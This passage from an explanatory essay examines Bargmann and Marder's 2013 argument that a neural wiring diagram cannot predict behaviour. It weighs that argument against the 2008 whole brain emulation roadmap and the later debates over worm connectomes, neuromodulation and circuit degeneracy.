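# Bargmann and Marder's "connectome is not enough" objection to whole brain emulation

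## The worm's wiring diagram and the 2008 plan for emulating a brain

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Engineers would scan the structure of a particular brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a program that behaves as that brain would. In 2013 the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder argued that a complete map of the connections in a nervous system is not enough to predict what the system will do. They did not discuss uploading, but its critics have since made the argument a standard objection. The strength of the objection depends on what such a map contains and on how the people planning brain emulation meant to use it.

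### Neurons and the links between them

A neuron is a cell that receives signals, combines them as changes in the voltage across its membrane, and passes the result on through long thin branches called neurites. The voltage changes because charged atoms flow through ion channels, protein pores in the membrane that open and close. Neurons differ in which channels they have, so the same input can make one neuron fire a steady train of pulses and leave another silent. Sensory neurons pick up information from the world, motor neurons drive muscles, and interneurons carry signals between them.

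Most maps of nervous systems record two kinds of link. At a chemical synapse, one neuron releases a transmitter, a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). A gap junction, or electrical synapse, is a channel that joins two neurons directly and lets current pass between them.

Neurons also release neuromodulators, such as dopamine and many small proteins (neuropeptides). These change how other neurons and synapses behave, often at a distance and for seconds to hours. According to Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, a prediction from wiring and synaptic strengths may be quite wrong if one does not know which neuromodulators are present.

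A wiring diagram, or connectome, lists which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011) write it as a square table in which the entry $A_{ij}$ is the number of synaptic contacts from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. They record gap junctions in a separate table and treat them as running both ways. No entry is negative, because the images used to make the table do not show whether a worm's synapse is excitatory, inhibitory or modulatory.

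### From slices to a diagram

The pictures come from electron microscopes because the thinnest neurites, about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), are too fine for a light microscope to separate. *A Pipeline for Volume Electron Microscopy of the Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* (Mulcahy, Witvliet and colleagues, 2018) describes how a modern laboratory makes them. Researchers freeze the worm under high pressure within 30 seconds of taking it from its food, so that the tissue keeps its natural shape. They fix it chemically, stain it with heavy metals for contrast and set it in resin. Then they cut the block into slices at most 50 nanometres thick, photograph the slices at one or two nanometres per pixel, and align the photographs by computer into a three-dimensional stack.

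The remaining step is tracing, in which someone follows each neurite from slice to slice, usually by placing a point at its centre, and marks every synapse along the way. Mulcahy and colleagues have three people mark the synapses independently, because identifying small synapses and gap junctions is partly a matter of judgement.

### The map of 1986

The first animal to go through this process whole, or nearly whole, was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent soil worm one millimetre long. The molecular biologist Sydney Brenner chose it in the 1960s because he wanted an animal with convenient genetics, some behaviour, and a body small enough to fit in the window of an electron microscope.

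Brenner also expected a lot from the wiring diagram. Ankeny (2001), in a history of the worm project, describes an "underlying hope" that detailed knowledge of the nervous system would lead fairly easily to the functions of its parts. Brenner expressed this hope most strongly in *The importance of finding the wiring diagram*, an interview recorded in 1994. He complained that ordinary explanations of behaviour are fragments, and that every new behaviour needs a new mechanism. To find out what the animal would do when glued to the bottom of a satellite, he said, you have to go up and look. With a complete wiring diagram, "you could compute from this, given certain inputs ...". Brenner was looking back after thirty years, and he had been more guarded at the time. Emmons (2015), in *The beginning of connectomics*, quotes his 1973 warning that behaviour is "very remote from the elementary actions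 of genes", and interprets him as believing that structure would be essential but insufficient.

Brenner's colleague John White first tried to do the tracing by computer, but the machine had 64 kilobytes of memory and was not powerful enough. White and the technician Eileen Southgate did most of the work by hand, following neurites with coloured pens across about 8,000 photographic prints. By Emmons's count, the project took 15 years from the day White started.

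*The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White and colleagues, 1986) reported 302 neurons, sorted into 118 classes by shape and connections. White and colleagues counted about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles. Their map is a composite of parts of four animals, one of them a male, which they could combine because the worm's neurons and connections are so alike from one animal to the next. They used a fifth animal to check the most tangled region. Varshney and colleagues later filled a major gap in the nerve cord that runs along the belly, and said that their own version was still incomplete.

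Researchers could explain a few behaviours from the wiring diagram. A worm backs away when something touches its head and moves forward when something touches its tail. Martin Chalfie, then in Brenner's laboratory, used the diagram to trace how touch-sensitive neurons in the head feed the circuit for backward movement and those in the tail feed the circuit for forward movement. He and his colleagues then killed these neurons with a laser, and the worms lost the responses, as the researchers had expected from the diagram.

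Most of the worm's behavior is harder to explain from its wiring diagram. Circuits in the nerve ring, a band of neurites around the throat that is the nearest thing the worm has to a brain, control its search for food and most of its other choices. Emmons writes that the neurons there are so heavily cross-connected that one can get from almost any of them to almost any other in a few steps, and that no clear circuits stood out.

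White and colleagues wrote that knowing the network's structure "does not in itself provide any answers" about how it functions, though it lets one ask better questions. They admitted to "an almost irresistible desire to speculate" about function and said they would try to resist it. They also noted that their pictures could not show some signals, such as those carried by peptide transmitters that act over a distance with no visible point of contact.

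Neuroscientists still disagreed about the value of the map decades later. At a public debate in 2012, Anthony Movshon of New York University said that the connectome "by itself has not explained anything". Bargmann, who was in the audience, disagreed and told Scientific American that her laboratory starts from the wiring diagrams in every experiment. The two statements are compatible, but the difference matters for emulation because a map can be indispensable for designing experiments and still be useless as a program to run. In 2018 White helped to organise the Royal Society meeting *Connectome to behaviour*, whose announcement called predicting the worm's behaviour from its wiring diagram "an enduring challenge" after thirty years.

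### What the 2008 roadmap proposed

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), from Oxford, was the fullest early plan for emulating a brain. They drew on a two-day workshop with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing, and presented the plan as a first draft.

They begin by separating emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes that lead to them. A footnote gives a stricter version. Take a system whose state $x$ changes from moment to moment by a rule $f$ that depends on the input $I$, and whose output $O$ depends on the state by a rule $g$:

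$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t)).$$

A second system, with its own state $X$ and rules $F$ and $G$, simulates the first if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if it also has $F = f$, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. A familiar example is a program that lets a new computer run an old one's software. It reproduces the old machine's processor and memory but not the currents in its circuits.

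No emulation of a brain is likely to meet the strict definition. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until two copies diverge, and even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model's behaviour would still diverge from the original's, but only in ways that the original might itself have behaved.

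They also define levels of success. A list of parts, a complete scan and a database that joins the two are milestones, but not yet emulation. The first real success would be a model that shows the basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness. The next would be a model with the species' full range of behaviour and learning, followed by an individual emulation, which resembles a particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. Someone who knew the animal should be able to recognise it from the emulation. They set aside whether the result would be conscious or the same person. On this scale the 1986 worm map is an early milestone, because it provides only part of a database and combines data from several worms.

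Getting from a brain to an emulation would take three capabilities:

- **Scanning.** Preserve the brain, slice it and image all of it, finely enough to resolve the smallest structures that matter and in a way that detects the functionally relevant properties of the tissue.
- **Interpretation.** Turn the images into a model. Software would trace the neurons, find the synapses, identify types of cell, and estimate the numbers that govern how each cell and synapse behaves.
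- **Simulation.** Run the model on a computer with enough memory and speed, connected to a simulated body and surroundings.

Much of the plan's appeal is that nobody would need to know how a brain produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom propose that a database of the low-level parts, together with local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, would be enough. For example, if rhythmic activity across many neurons binds the features of an object into one perception, a correct model of the neurons would produce that rhythm even if its builders had never heard of it. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that builders would still need a broad grasp of low-level processes to know which data to collect, and some grasp of the higher ones to test whether the model works.

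Brenner wanted the wiring diagram to explain the animal, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom would settle for a faithful copy that no one understands. Failure to explain the worm from its wiring diagram therefore does not count directly against their plan, but failure to obtain the right parts and rules would.

### How much detail a copy needs

Sandberg and Bostrom's answer to how small the parts of the copy must be rests on an assumption they call scale separation. They assume that somewhere between single atoms and the whole brain there is a level below which one can ignore the finer detail, because it affects what happens above only through a few summary quantities. In a laser, for example, huge numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating field, yet one can predict the growth and decay of the beam's modes from large-scale quantities alone. Similarly, one can follow the logic of a program without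 tracking the electric currents that carry it out. But not every system has scale separation. In a turbulent fluid, one has to simulate the small swirls to predict the large ones.

In 2008 nobody knew whether brains have a break between scales, as lasers do, or have none, like turbulence. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so small causes can have large effects. They thought a break was possible at the synapse, where a simple rule for signals and strengths might stand in for the detailed chemistry. They also accepted that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no break exists at any scale.

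To discuss the options they use a list of eleven levels of detail, from abstract models of thinking at level 1 to quantum physics at level 11. Three levels in the middle matter most:

| Level | What the model contains |
|---|---|
| 4, spiking neural network | Neurons and their connections, plus how each neuron fires and the changing state of each synapse |
| 5, electrophysiology | All of level 4, plus the types, properties and states of ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages and "modulation states" |
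| 6, metabolome | All of level 5, plus concentrations of transmitters and of the products of metabolism in each compartment of the cell |

In an informal poll, workshop participants roughly agreed that emulation would require levels 4 to 6. Two hoped that something more abstract would be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9, which describe the states of protein complexes and their locations in the cell. John Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual brain, and that fully accounting for the effects of ion channels and the cell's internal chemistry would probably take level 6 or finer. The poll is good evidence of what the planners had in mind, but weak evidence of how much detail an emulation needs, because the participants were already interested in the project.

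*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* calls for more than a wiring diagram. Even its level 4 requires the firing properties of each neuron and the state of each synapse, and a table of synapse counts contains neither. Level 5 includes ion channels and the effects of modulation. Anyone who objects that a brain depends on these things is repeating part of the plan's specification.

The proposed scan would not capture everything the specification called for. For levels 4 to 6, the workshop's consensus was a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, meaning pixels five nanometres on a side in slices 50 nanometres thick. White and colleagues had cut their worms to about the same thickness for the 1986 map. Such a scan shows the shapes of neurons and where they touch. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that electron microscopy, the only method that seemed to have the resolution to reach synapses, is limited in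 what it can reveal about chemical state. By 2008 the worm's connections had been in print for 22 years, but biologists still lacked detailed measurements of how its cells behave electrically. One of the roadmap's milestones was therefore a "complete inventory" that would add those measurements to the wiring.

Sandberg and Bostrom considered it one of the plan's main uncertainties whether the missing quantities could be worked out from the images. If the behavior of a neuron or synapse can be inferred from its appearance, an electron microscope and good software might be enough. If not, emulation would need a hybrid method or a new kind of scanner. They suggested testing this by scanning a neural system whose workings are already known and seeing whether anyone can recover those workings from the images.

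## What Bargmann and Marder argued in 2013

Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder each study a small nervous system whose connections biologists mapped decades ago. Bargmann, of Rockefeller University, works on how the worm's genes and neurons produce its behaviour. Marder, of Brandeis University, works on the stomatogastric ganglion (STG), a cluster of about 27 neurons that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. In *From the connectome to brain function*, a 2013 review in *Nature Methods*, they asked what a biologist needs besides a wiring diagram to understand how such a system works.

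Their two diagrams came from different methods. White and colleagues traced the worm's connections in electron microscope images, knowing almost nothing about what the neurons did. Researchers mapped the STG largely by recording from its neurons, so its diagram contains information about neural activity, which the worm's lacks. It shows, for example, that the chemical synapses between STG neurons are all inhibitory. If the STG's rhythms are still hard to predict from its diagram, missing information about excitation and inhibition cannot be the whole explanation.

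### Which connections matter

The worm's best understood behaviour is its response to touch, which Chalfie traced in the 1980s. Chalfie told Scientific American that the connectome was "absolutely critical" to that work, because without it nobody would have known which cells connected to which. Other laboratories copied his method of killing neurons and observing what the worm could no longer do. By 2013 they had found functions for over 60% of its neuron types.

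Bargmann and Marder wrote that this success "hides a surprising failure". Biologists knew the function of most of the neurons but not of most of the connections. A sensory neuron called PLM detects touch on the tail. It makes 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neuron, yet only one of those classes, an interneuron called PVC, is essential for the response. PLM connects to PVC through two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. The mismatch is greater at the head, where the touch sensors ALM and AVM make 58 synapses, of which only two, both gap junctions, form the key link to an interneuron called AVD.

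Synapse counts were a poor guide to which connections mattered in every worm circuit that researchers had worked out, and early guesses about how information flowed through the diagram were largely wrong. The evidence about individual synapses is indirect, because killing a cell with a laser removes all its connections at once. PLM's other 27 synapses may be useful in another situation, but a biologist could not tell from the diagram what they did, or that escape from a touch did not depend on them.

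Bargmann and Marder argued that a circuit's behaviour can't be read from its anatomy because each wiring diagram allows many possible outcomes. Their clearest example is ADL, a sensory neuron that responds to a pheromone (a chemical that worms use to signal to each other). ADL's chemical synapses drive the worm away from the pheromone, while its gap junctions encourage worms to gather together. ADL can switch between these opposite behaviours as circumstances change, although its connections stay the same. A complete list of those connections would include both circuits but wouldn't show which one the worm was using.

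The STG has many similar conflicts. Many pairs of its neurons inhibit each other through chemical synapses and also share an electrical synapse. Many pairs also influence each other by more than one route. For instance, the neuron PD inhibits the neuron IC directly, but can also affect it through a third neuron, LP, which has an electrical connection to IC. Predicting the combined effect requires knowing how strong each route is at the time.

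### How neuromodulators change a circuit

Bargmann had already argued in *Beyond the connectome* (2012) that neuromodulators make wiring diagrams incomplete. Neurons often release neuromodulators near a synapse, along with an ordinary transmitter, but the neuromodulators can spread much further. Other cells release them without forming a definite synapse, and some neuromodulators travel through the circulation as hormones. As a result, Bargmann and Marder wrote, "the targets of neuromodulation are invisible to the electron microscope".

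Neuromodulators can alter every neuron and synapse in the STG. Depending on which ones are present, a synapse that is visible in the anatomy may have no effect, and a neuron may switch from steady firing to bursts. A modulator can also start or stop a whole circuit, or change its speed and the order in which its neurons fire.

Modulation also blurs the boundaries between circuits. The STG produces two rhythms, a pyloric rhythm that filters food about once a second and a slower gastric mill rhythm that chews it. Diagrams usually divide the neurons into a pyloric circuit and a gastric one, but the two groups are densely interconnected, and many neurons switch from one rhythm to the other.

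In the worm, modulation can disable part of a circuit while the rest keeps working. Several sensory neurons, including ADL, have gap junctions with a central neuron called RMG, and the signals that reach RMG this way make worms gather together. NPR-1, a neuropeptide receptor, inhibits RMG and effectively silences this gap-junction circuit, but the sensory neurons can still act through their chemical synapses. Two worms with identical wiring could therefore behave differently towards other worms if NPR-1 were more active in one of them.

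Modulation can be measured, but the tools available in 2013 were poor. Biochemical methods could detect a modulator in a piece of tissue but were much worse at detecting it near a particular synapse. A new genetic method could show which receptors had been active, but only over hours, while modulation can change within seconds. Bargmann and Marder also pointed out that several modulators usually act at once and at many sites, so measuring them one at a time would not be enough.

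### The behaviour of single neurons

Even in a circuit with no competing pathways or neuromodulators, the wiring alone would not determine the circuit's activity, because neurons differ in their ion channels. Bargmann and Marder illustrated this with an experiment that Sharp, Skinner and Marder published in 1996, on about the simplest circuit that can produce a rhythm.

Sharp and colleagues used a dynamic clamp to connect two STG neurons that had no synapse between them. This device measures a living neuron's voltage, computes the current that a chosen synapse or ion channel would carry at that voltage, and injects that current into the cell. The neuron then behaves as if it had that synapse or channel, and the experimenter can set its strength. When each neuron was given an artificial inhibitory synapse onto the other, the two cells began to fire in alternation.

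They then kept the wiring fixed and changed one quantity at a time. In one series they varied the strength of the synapses, using conductances (a measure of how easily current flows) of 50, 60 and 80 nanosiemens. In another they varied a membrane current called $I_h$, which flows into a neuron when its voltage becomes more negative. Either change dramatically altered how long each cycle of the rhythm lasted. Bargmann and Marder concluded that one cannot work out the activity of even two neurons from a wiring diagram without also knowing the strength and timing of the synapses and the kinds and amounts of current in each cell.

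This is the clearest evidence in their paper, because the experimenters used real neurons and controlled the wiring completely. It concerns wiring diagrams in the narrow sense. Such a diagram leaves out ordinary physical quantities, which a computer supplied in this experiment.

### Degeneracy

So far the examples have shown one wiring diagram producing many outputs. Marder's work on the STG also led to a converse finding, that many different sets of parameters can produce the same output. Biologists call this degeneracy. The two claims are easy to confuse, and an equation helps to keep them apart. Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, describe a network of neurons with an equation of this form:

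$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a(x_i, p_i) + \sum_{j \in W_i} c(x_j, x_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is the state of neuron $i$, including its voltage, and $dx_i/dt$ is the rate at which that state changes. The function $a$ describes what the neuron would do by itself, given its parameters $p_i$, such as how many ion channels of each type it has. $W_i$ is the set of neurons that connect to neuron $i$, and $c$ describes the effect of each connection. A wiring diagram supplies $W_i$, but not $a$, $p_i$ or $c$.

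Changing $p_i$ or $c$ can change the rhythm even when the wiring $W_i$ is fixed, so nobody can predict the output from the wiring alone. Because of degeneracy, very different values of the parameters $p_i$ can produce practically the same activity, so nobody can infer a unique set of parameters from the activity. This matters to anyone who hopes to fill the gaps in a brain emulation by fitting it to recordings.

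Bargmann and Marder illustrated degeneracy with Gutierrez, O'Leary and Marder's (2013) computer model of five neurons. Two inhibit each other and alternate in a fast rhythm, and another two do the same in a slow rhythm. The fifth, the hub, is connected to both pairs and at first fires in time with the slow pair. Weakening the chemical synapses onto the hub, the electrical synapses, or the inhibition within each pair can make it join the fast pair. An observer who saw only that the hub had changed rhythm could not tell which of these had happened.

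#### Twenty million model circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) had earlier tested degeneracy on a much larger scale, with a model of the lobster's pyloric circuit. They reduced the circuit to three model cells: a pacemaker that stands for the electrically coupled AB and PD neurons, and one cell each for the LP and PY neurons. They had five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all with realistic activity but with different amounts of the various ion channels. Seven inhibitory synapses joined the cells. Each of the four onto the pacemaker or LP could take five strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens, and each of the three onto PY could take six. The number of possible circuits was therefore

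$$(5 \times 5 \times 6) \times (5^4 \times 6^3) = 20{,}250{,}000.$$

Prinz and colleagues simulated all of them. In a living lobster, the pacemaker, LP and PY fire bursts of pulses in that order, over and over. About 20% of the model circuits (4,047,375) produced bursts in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test to 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst. Every feature had to fall within two standard deviations of its average in recordings from 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

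The successful circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of model neurons. Six of the seven synapses could take any strength in the tested range, including zero, so some circuits lacked a connection that others had. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits. This synapse is also weak in real animals. When Prinz and colleagues selected groups of circuits whose rhythms matched to within 10% on all 15 features, most synapses still varied over their full range.

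The same database contains circuits that share a wiring diagram but produce different outputs. Prinz and colleagues show five circuits with identical synaptic strengths but different model neurons. In one, LP fires continuously while the other two cells are silent, and in another all three burst in the correct order.

The parameter values still matter. Although many widely scattered sets of values succeeded, almost 98% of the circuits failed the stricter test, so anyone who filled in the missing numbers at random would very probably get the rhythm wrong. Prinz and colleagues concluded that a circuit needs a well-balanced combination of values, in which a change in one can compensate for a change in another.

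Their model was also simplified, leaving out two kinds of neuron and treating each cell as a single compartment with no branches. Still, measurements in real animals are consistent with its result, since the amount of a given membrane current in the same identified neuron can differ severalfold between animals. Later models have also reproduced the result. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, a set of model pyloric circuits all had the same sequence of burst starts and ends, yet seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the permitted range.

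*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes 100 model circuits with different parameters and similar rhythms. The rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own ion channels. This is discouraging for the use of wiring diagrams, because a count of synapses gives some hint of how strong a connection is but none about the channels in the cell.

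#### Circuits that match until something changes

Differences between two circuits that produce the same rhythm are unimportant only while conditions stay the same. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, a later study of the pyloric circuit, calls such differences "cryptic" because they do not appear in the normal rhythm but a disturbance can reveal them.

Suppose two neurons fire identically, but one relies heavily on a certain type of ion channel, while the other has few of them and compensates with other channels. If a neuromodulator halves the number of open channels of that type, the first neuron may stop bursting while the second hardly changes. Prinz and colleagues had already suggested that many of their successful circuits might no longer qualify if they also had to work properly under the influence of modulators.

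Fyon and colleagues studied the problem in a simulated animal that has to switch from a gallop to a trot. Their model neurons, based on those of the STG, have seven types of ion channel. Whether a neuron fires steadily or in bursts depends on three weighted sums of its channel conductances, each describing the cell's response on a different timescale. Many combinations of conductances give the same three sums, which is why the neurons are degenerate. For the same reason, a modulator that follows one fixed rule can push similar-looking neurons into different states.

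Fyon and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a controller that adjusts some of each neuron's conductances, according to the neuron's present condition, until the three sums reach their targets. They tried it on 200 networks with the same wiring and synaptic strengths, in which the neurons' conductances differed by up to a factor of five. All 200 switched from gallop to trot. Degenerate circuits can therefore respond reliably to modulation, at least in simulation, if the modulation adapts to each cell. A copy with the right wiring and resting rhythm, but the wrong conductances or modulation rule, could still fail to switch gaits.

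Wiring also mattered in these simulations. In a simpler version of the network, a single neuron, rather than a symmetrical pair, controlled each gait. Fyon and colleagues proved that this arrangement cannot produce a steady gallop, whatever its parameters, and in 20 simulations from different starting points it never settled into one. This fits Bargmann and Marder's view that a connectivity diagram establishes which configurations are possible, while modulators and other conditions determine which of them the circuit adopts.

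### The retina, and the uses of a map

Bargmann and Marder used the vertebrate retina, which has millions of neurons of about 60 types, to argue that the worm and the crab's stomach are not special cases. The retina too has parallel pathways, a mixture of chemical and electrical synapses, and neurons with very different electrical properties. Around dawn, some of its cells release dopamine, which switches the retina from night vision to day vision, partly by closing gap junctions, which reduces the signal from the rods, the receptors that work in dim light. Its circuits also adjust to a new scene within seconds. A brief period of visual stimulation can reverse the direction of movement that some of its output cells seem to respond to.

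The retina makes it unlikely that the problem is limited to invertebrates, although it is only one part of the vertebrate nervous system and is unusually easy to study because it sits apart from the rest of the brain and receives little feedback from it. Most other regions exchange signals with distant ones, so a map of one region omits many of the inputs that affect it. Understanding one small patch of a large circuit is also not enough to understand the whole. Some retinal cells, for example, detect motion by combining information across a wide area, which no cell that sees a single point could do.

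Bargmann and Marder valued connectomes. They called the worm reconstruction "heroic", expected the new large-scale maps to bring "invaluable insights", and said precise maps let different laboratories combine their results on the same cells. They advised supplementing the maps by recording activity, manipulating circuits, building models, and gathering molecular information about the same cells. To understand how information flows, they wrote, "there will be no substitute for recording activity".

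Bargmann and Marder were more doubtful about very detailed models. They found it hard to imagine a useful model that included every connection seen in the electron microscope, because its builders would have to make an enormous number of assumptions about other circuit parameters, which would probably change with each modulatory state. They also worried that such a model would be as hard to understand as the brain itself. They thought the greatest challenge was finding ways for people to make sense of the data, and they ended by joking about a machine that would understand the brain better than people can. They did not discuss whether such a machine could be a copy of a particular brain. A model that nobody understood would disappoint them, but Sandberg and Bostrom would accept it if it behaved correctly. The need for the other circuit parameters is a difficulty for both pairs.

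Bargmann and Marder's paper appeared in a special issue on brain mapping. The journal's announcement of the issue, "It's time to map the brain", was enthusiastic about the new technology but also called for molecular data and recordings of living brains, and warned that gathering data would not provide the answers by itself. The same issue included a defence of the maps, Morgan and Lichtman's "Why not connectomics?", which cites earlier work by both Bargmann and Marder. Morgan and Lichtman accepted that wiring diagrams have limitations, but argued that the diagrams would reveal essential features of neural circuits that scientists could not discover in any other way. Work on the retina supports their argument, since electron microscopy had already revealed many classes of connection there that physiological studies had missed.

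## The objection to brain emulation and its advocates' replies

To turn Bargmann and Marder's paper into an argument against brain emulation, a critic has to add a claim about what a brain scan can deliver. The full argument goes like this:

1. An emulation behaves like the original brain only if its circuit parameters are about right. These include the sign, strength and timing of each synapse, the ion channels of each neuron and the effects of neuromodulators.
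2. A wiring diagram does not fix those parameters.
3. A scan of a preserved brain yields only a wiring diagram.
4. Therefore a scan of a preserved brain is not enough for an emulation.

Both sides mostly accept the first two premises, which Sandberg and Bostrom's specification and Sharp and colleagues' two-neuron experiment support. They disagree about whether a scan yields only wiring. Bargmann and Marder gave a partial reason to think it does, which is that an electron microscope does not show where neuromodulators act. However, they did not claim that no scan could ever recover the missing quantities.

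Advocates have two ways to deny that an emulation would rely on wiring alone. A scan might record more than wiring, such as the size of each synapse or the positions of labelled proteins. The builders could also combine the scan with general knowledge from other brains about how each type of neuron and synapse works. This report calls such a plan structure-based emulation. To object to it, a critic needs the stronger premise that even a rich scan, read by someone who knows everything about the cell types, leaves out something important.

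### Mandelbaum's case against the connectome

In *Everything and More* (2022), published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum quotes the 2013 paper's account of modulators silencing whole circuits and argues that the mind depends on more than connections. Antidepressants, for instance, act on serotonin rather than on wiring. Even Morgan and Lichtman, in their defence of connectomes, admitted that drugs can cause sleep or hallucinations, probably without changing the connectome. Mandelbaum concludes that emulation will need much more data than its supporters suppose if the details that matter lie below the level of the neuron, and that it may never be practical if they go down to individual molecules.

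The evidence supports the conclusion that wiring is not enough. It counts less against Sandberg and Bostrom's plan, because the plan called for much more than the wiring diagram Mandelbaum takes it to be copying. There are also many levels of detail between a wiring diagram and a molecule-by-molecule copy. Mandelbaum gets some details wrong too. He writes that connectomes leave out electrical connections, but the worm's has included gap junctions since 1986. He also takes a statement Bargmann and Marder made about the STG, concerning neuromodulation of every neuron and synapse, and applies it to the worm.

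Robin Hanson, an economist who took part in the Oxford workshop, replied on the blog Overcoming Bias before the article came out. In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, he wrote that "most everyone" had expected the pattern of connections to be insufficient, and that needing more detail means more work and a later date. This fairly corrects Mandelbaum's account of the plan, but leaves open whether a scan can capture the extra detail.

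### The exchange of 2015

Other critics use the worm itself as an argument against uploading. Cogburn, in *The Simulation That Failed*, calls it the best one. Michael Hendricks, who studies worms at McGill University, had cited the worm in 2015 in *The False Science of Cryonics*, an MIT Technology Review article attacking companies that freeze the dead in the hope of reviving or uploading them. Fight Aging! reprinted much of the article in *Neuroscientists Are Also Capable of Incoherent Arguments Against Cryonics*.

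Hendricks argued that if anyone could upload a brain, or even roughly simulate one, it should be the worm's, but that a static model of the worm's connections "lacks most of the information necessary to simulate the mind". A synapse contains thousands of proteins, whose exact composition determines how it behaves, and connectomics shows only whether the synapse exists. Hendricks added that the relevant details "are not generic". On this view, chemical modifications, gene regulation and the positions of molecules within a cell do not average out in a large brain, because memories consist of them. Merkle, in *Does Cryonics Offer False Hope?*, complained that the article gave no references, so Hendricks made the same point as Bargmann and Marder without citing them.

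Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who had started a prize for preserving the brain's synaptic circuitry, published a rebuttal, *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*. He said that the worm is hard to simulate because biologists know too little about how its types of neurons and synapses work. The case for uploading assumes that decades of "'side' experiments" will supply this knowledge. Hayworth had made a similar point in a letter quoted in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, on the blog jefftk. David Hall, who had helped to collect the worm's connection data, had told him that measurements of its neurons were too limited for anyone to spend time simulating the worm from them.

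Hayworth's own examples came from mammals. Some cells in the retina respond when light falls on the centre of their part of the visual field and others when the centre goes dark, and he expected an electron microscope map to show which were which. Textbooks already identify many synapses in the cortex as excitatory, and images give some indication of how strong a synapse is. Structure and general knowledge together do reveal function in these cases, but the cases are favourable ones. The part of the visual field a cell responds to is fairly stable, but how it responds at a given moment can depend on dopamine in the retina, which a map of the cell's connections does not show.

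He also pointed out that anyone could copy an image-recognition network by reading off its connection weights, even imprecisely. But the comparison works only if the side experiments succeed, because biologists don't yet know the rules that most neurons follow, whereas a programmer already knows the rule for every unit in the network.

Hendricks replied that the two of them agreed about most things, including that simulating a worm is possible in principle. But he doubted that learning always leaves a mark visible in a structural scan. His example was worms that learn to avoid salt concentrations they met while starving. This learning depends on a sensory neuron called ASER, which makes more than one form of an insulin receptor. One form stays mainly in the cell body, according to *DAF-2c signaling promotes taste avoidance after starvation in Caenorhabditis elegans*. Another, DAF-2c, works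 in the axon, the long branch that carries the neuron's output, as Nagashima, Iino and Tomioka (2019) describe in *DAF-16/FOXO promotes taste avoidance learning independently of axonal insulin-like signaling*. Hendricks cited work by Ohno and colleagues in which worms learned when a particular form of the receptor moved to a set of synapses. He recalled no evidence that the cells or synapses changed shape, although as far as he knew nobody had checked with an electron microscope.

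This example is a problem for anyone who plans to rely on electron microscope images alone. It is less of a problem for a scan that includes molecular labels, because a label for the receptor could show where it had gone, if preservation kept it in place.

Robert McIntyre, a brain-preservation researcher, then commented that the two men were using the word "connectome" differently. Hendricks meant a graph, in which neurons are featureless points joined by lines, while Hayworth meant everything one could infer from detailed images, given complete general knowledge of neurons. For example, someone might recognise a neuron's type from its shape and know from other experiments that all neurons of that type are excitatory. McIntyre agreed that the graph was not enough to simulate a worm. He asked Hendricks what could be missing from both detailed images and general knowledge of the animal.

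### What the roadmap had conceded

Sandberg and Bostrom had given one answer to McIntyre's question seven years earlier. Many synapses are silent because they lack working AMPA receptors, the proteins through which the receiving cell would normally respond. Stimulation can make these synapses active. Silent and active synapses look alike in electron micrographs, and Sandberg and Bostrom took this to suggest that one cannot always infer function from such images. They proposed adding a method that detects the receptors.

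They reviewed other clues and found them useful but incomplete. Cortical synapses with a thick layer of protein on the receiving side are mostly excitatory, and those with a thin layer appear to be inhibitory, with some exceptions. The size and appearance of the small sacs that hold transmitter can distinguish broad groups of transmitters but not individual ones. Some studies had found a link between shape and firing pattern in one common type of cortical neuron, and others had not.

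*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) came close to Bargmann and Marder's later argument about neuromodulators. It called modelling all modulatory interactions "probably crucial" because modulators affect mood, consciousness, learning and perception. Biologists then knew of more than 200 modulators and were still finding new ones. Emulating a brain would require identifying them all and modelling each one's effects quantitatively.

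Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that estimating an emulation's parameters from images was "the hardest and currently least understood issue" in interpreting a scan. One database they cited recorded 135 electrical, 234 geometric and 51 genetic measurements for each neuron. Their plan therefore already included the strong form of the objection, as an open research question that would help decide whether the programme was viable.

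### Are the brain's signals isolated?

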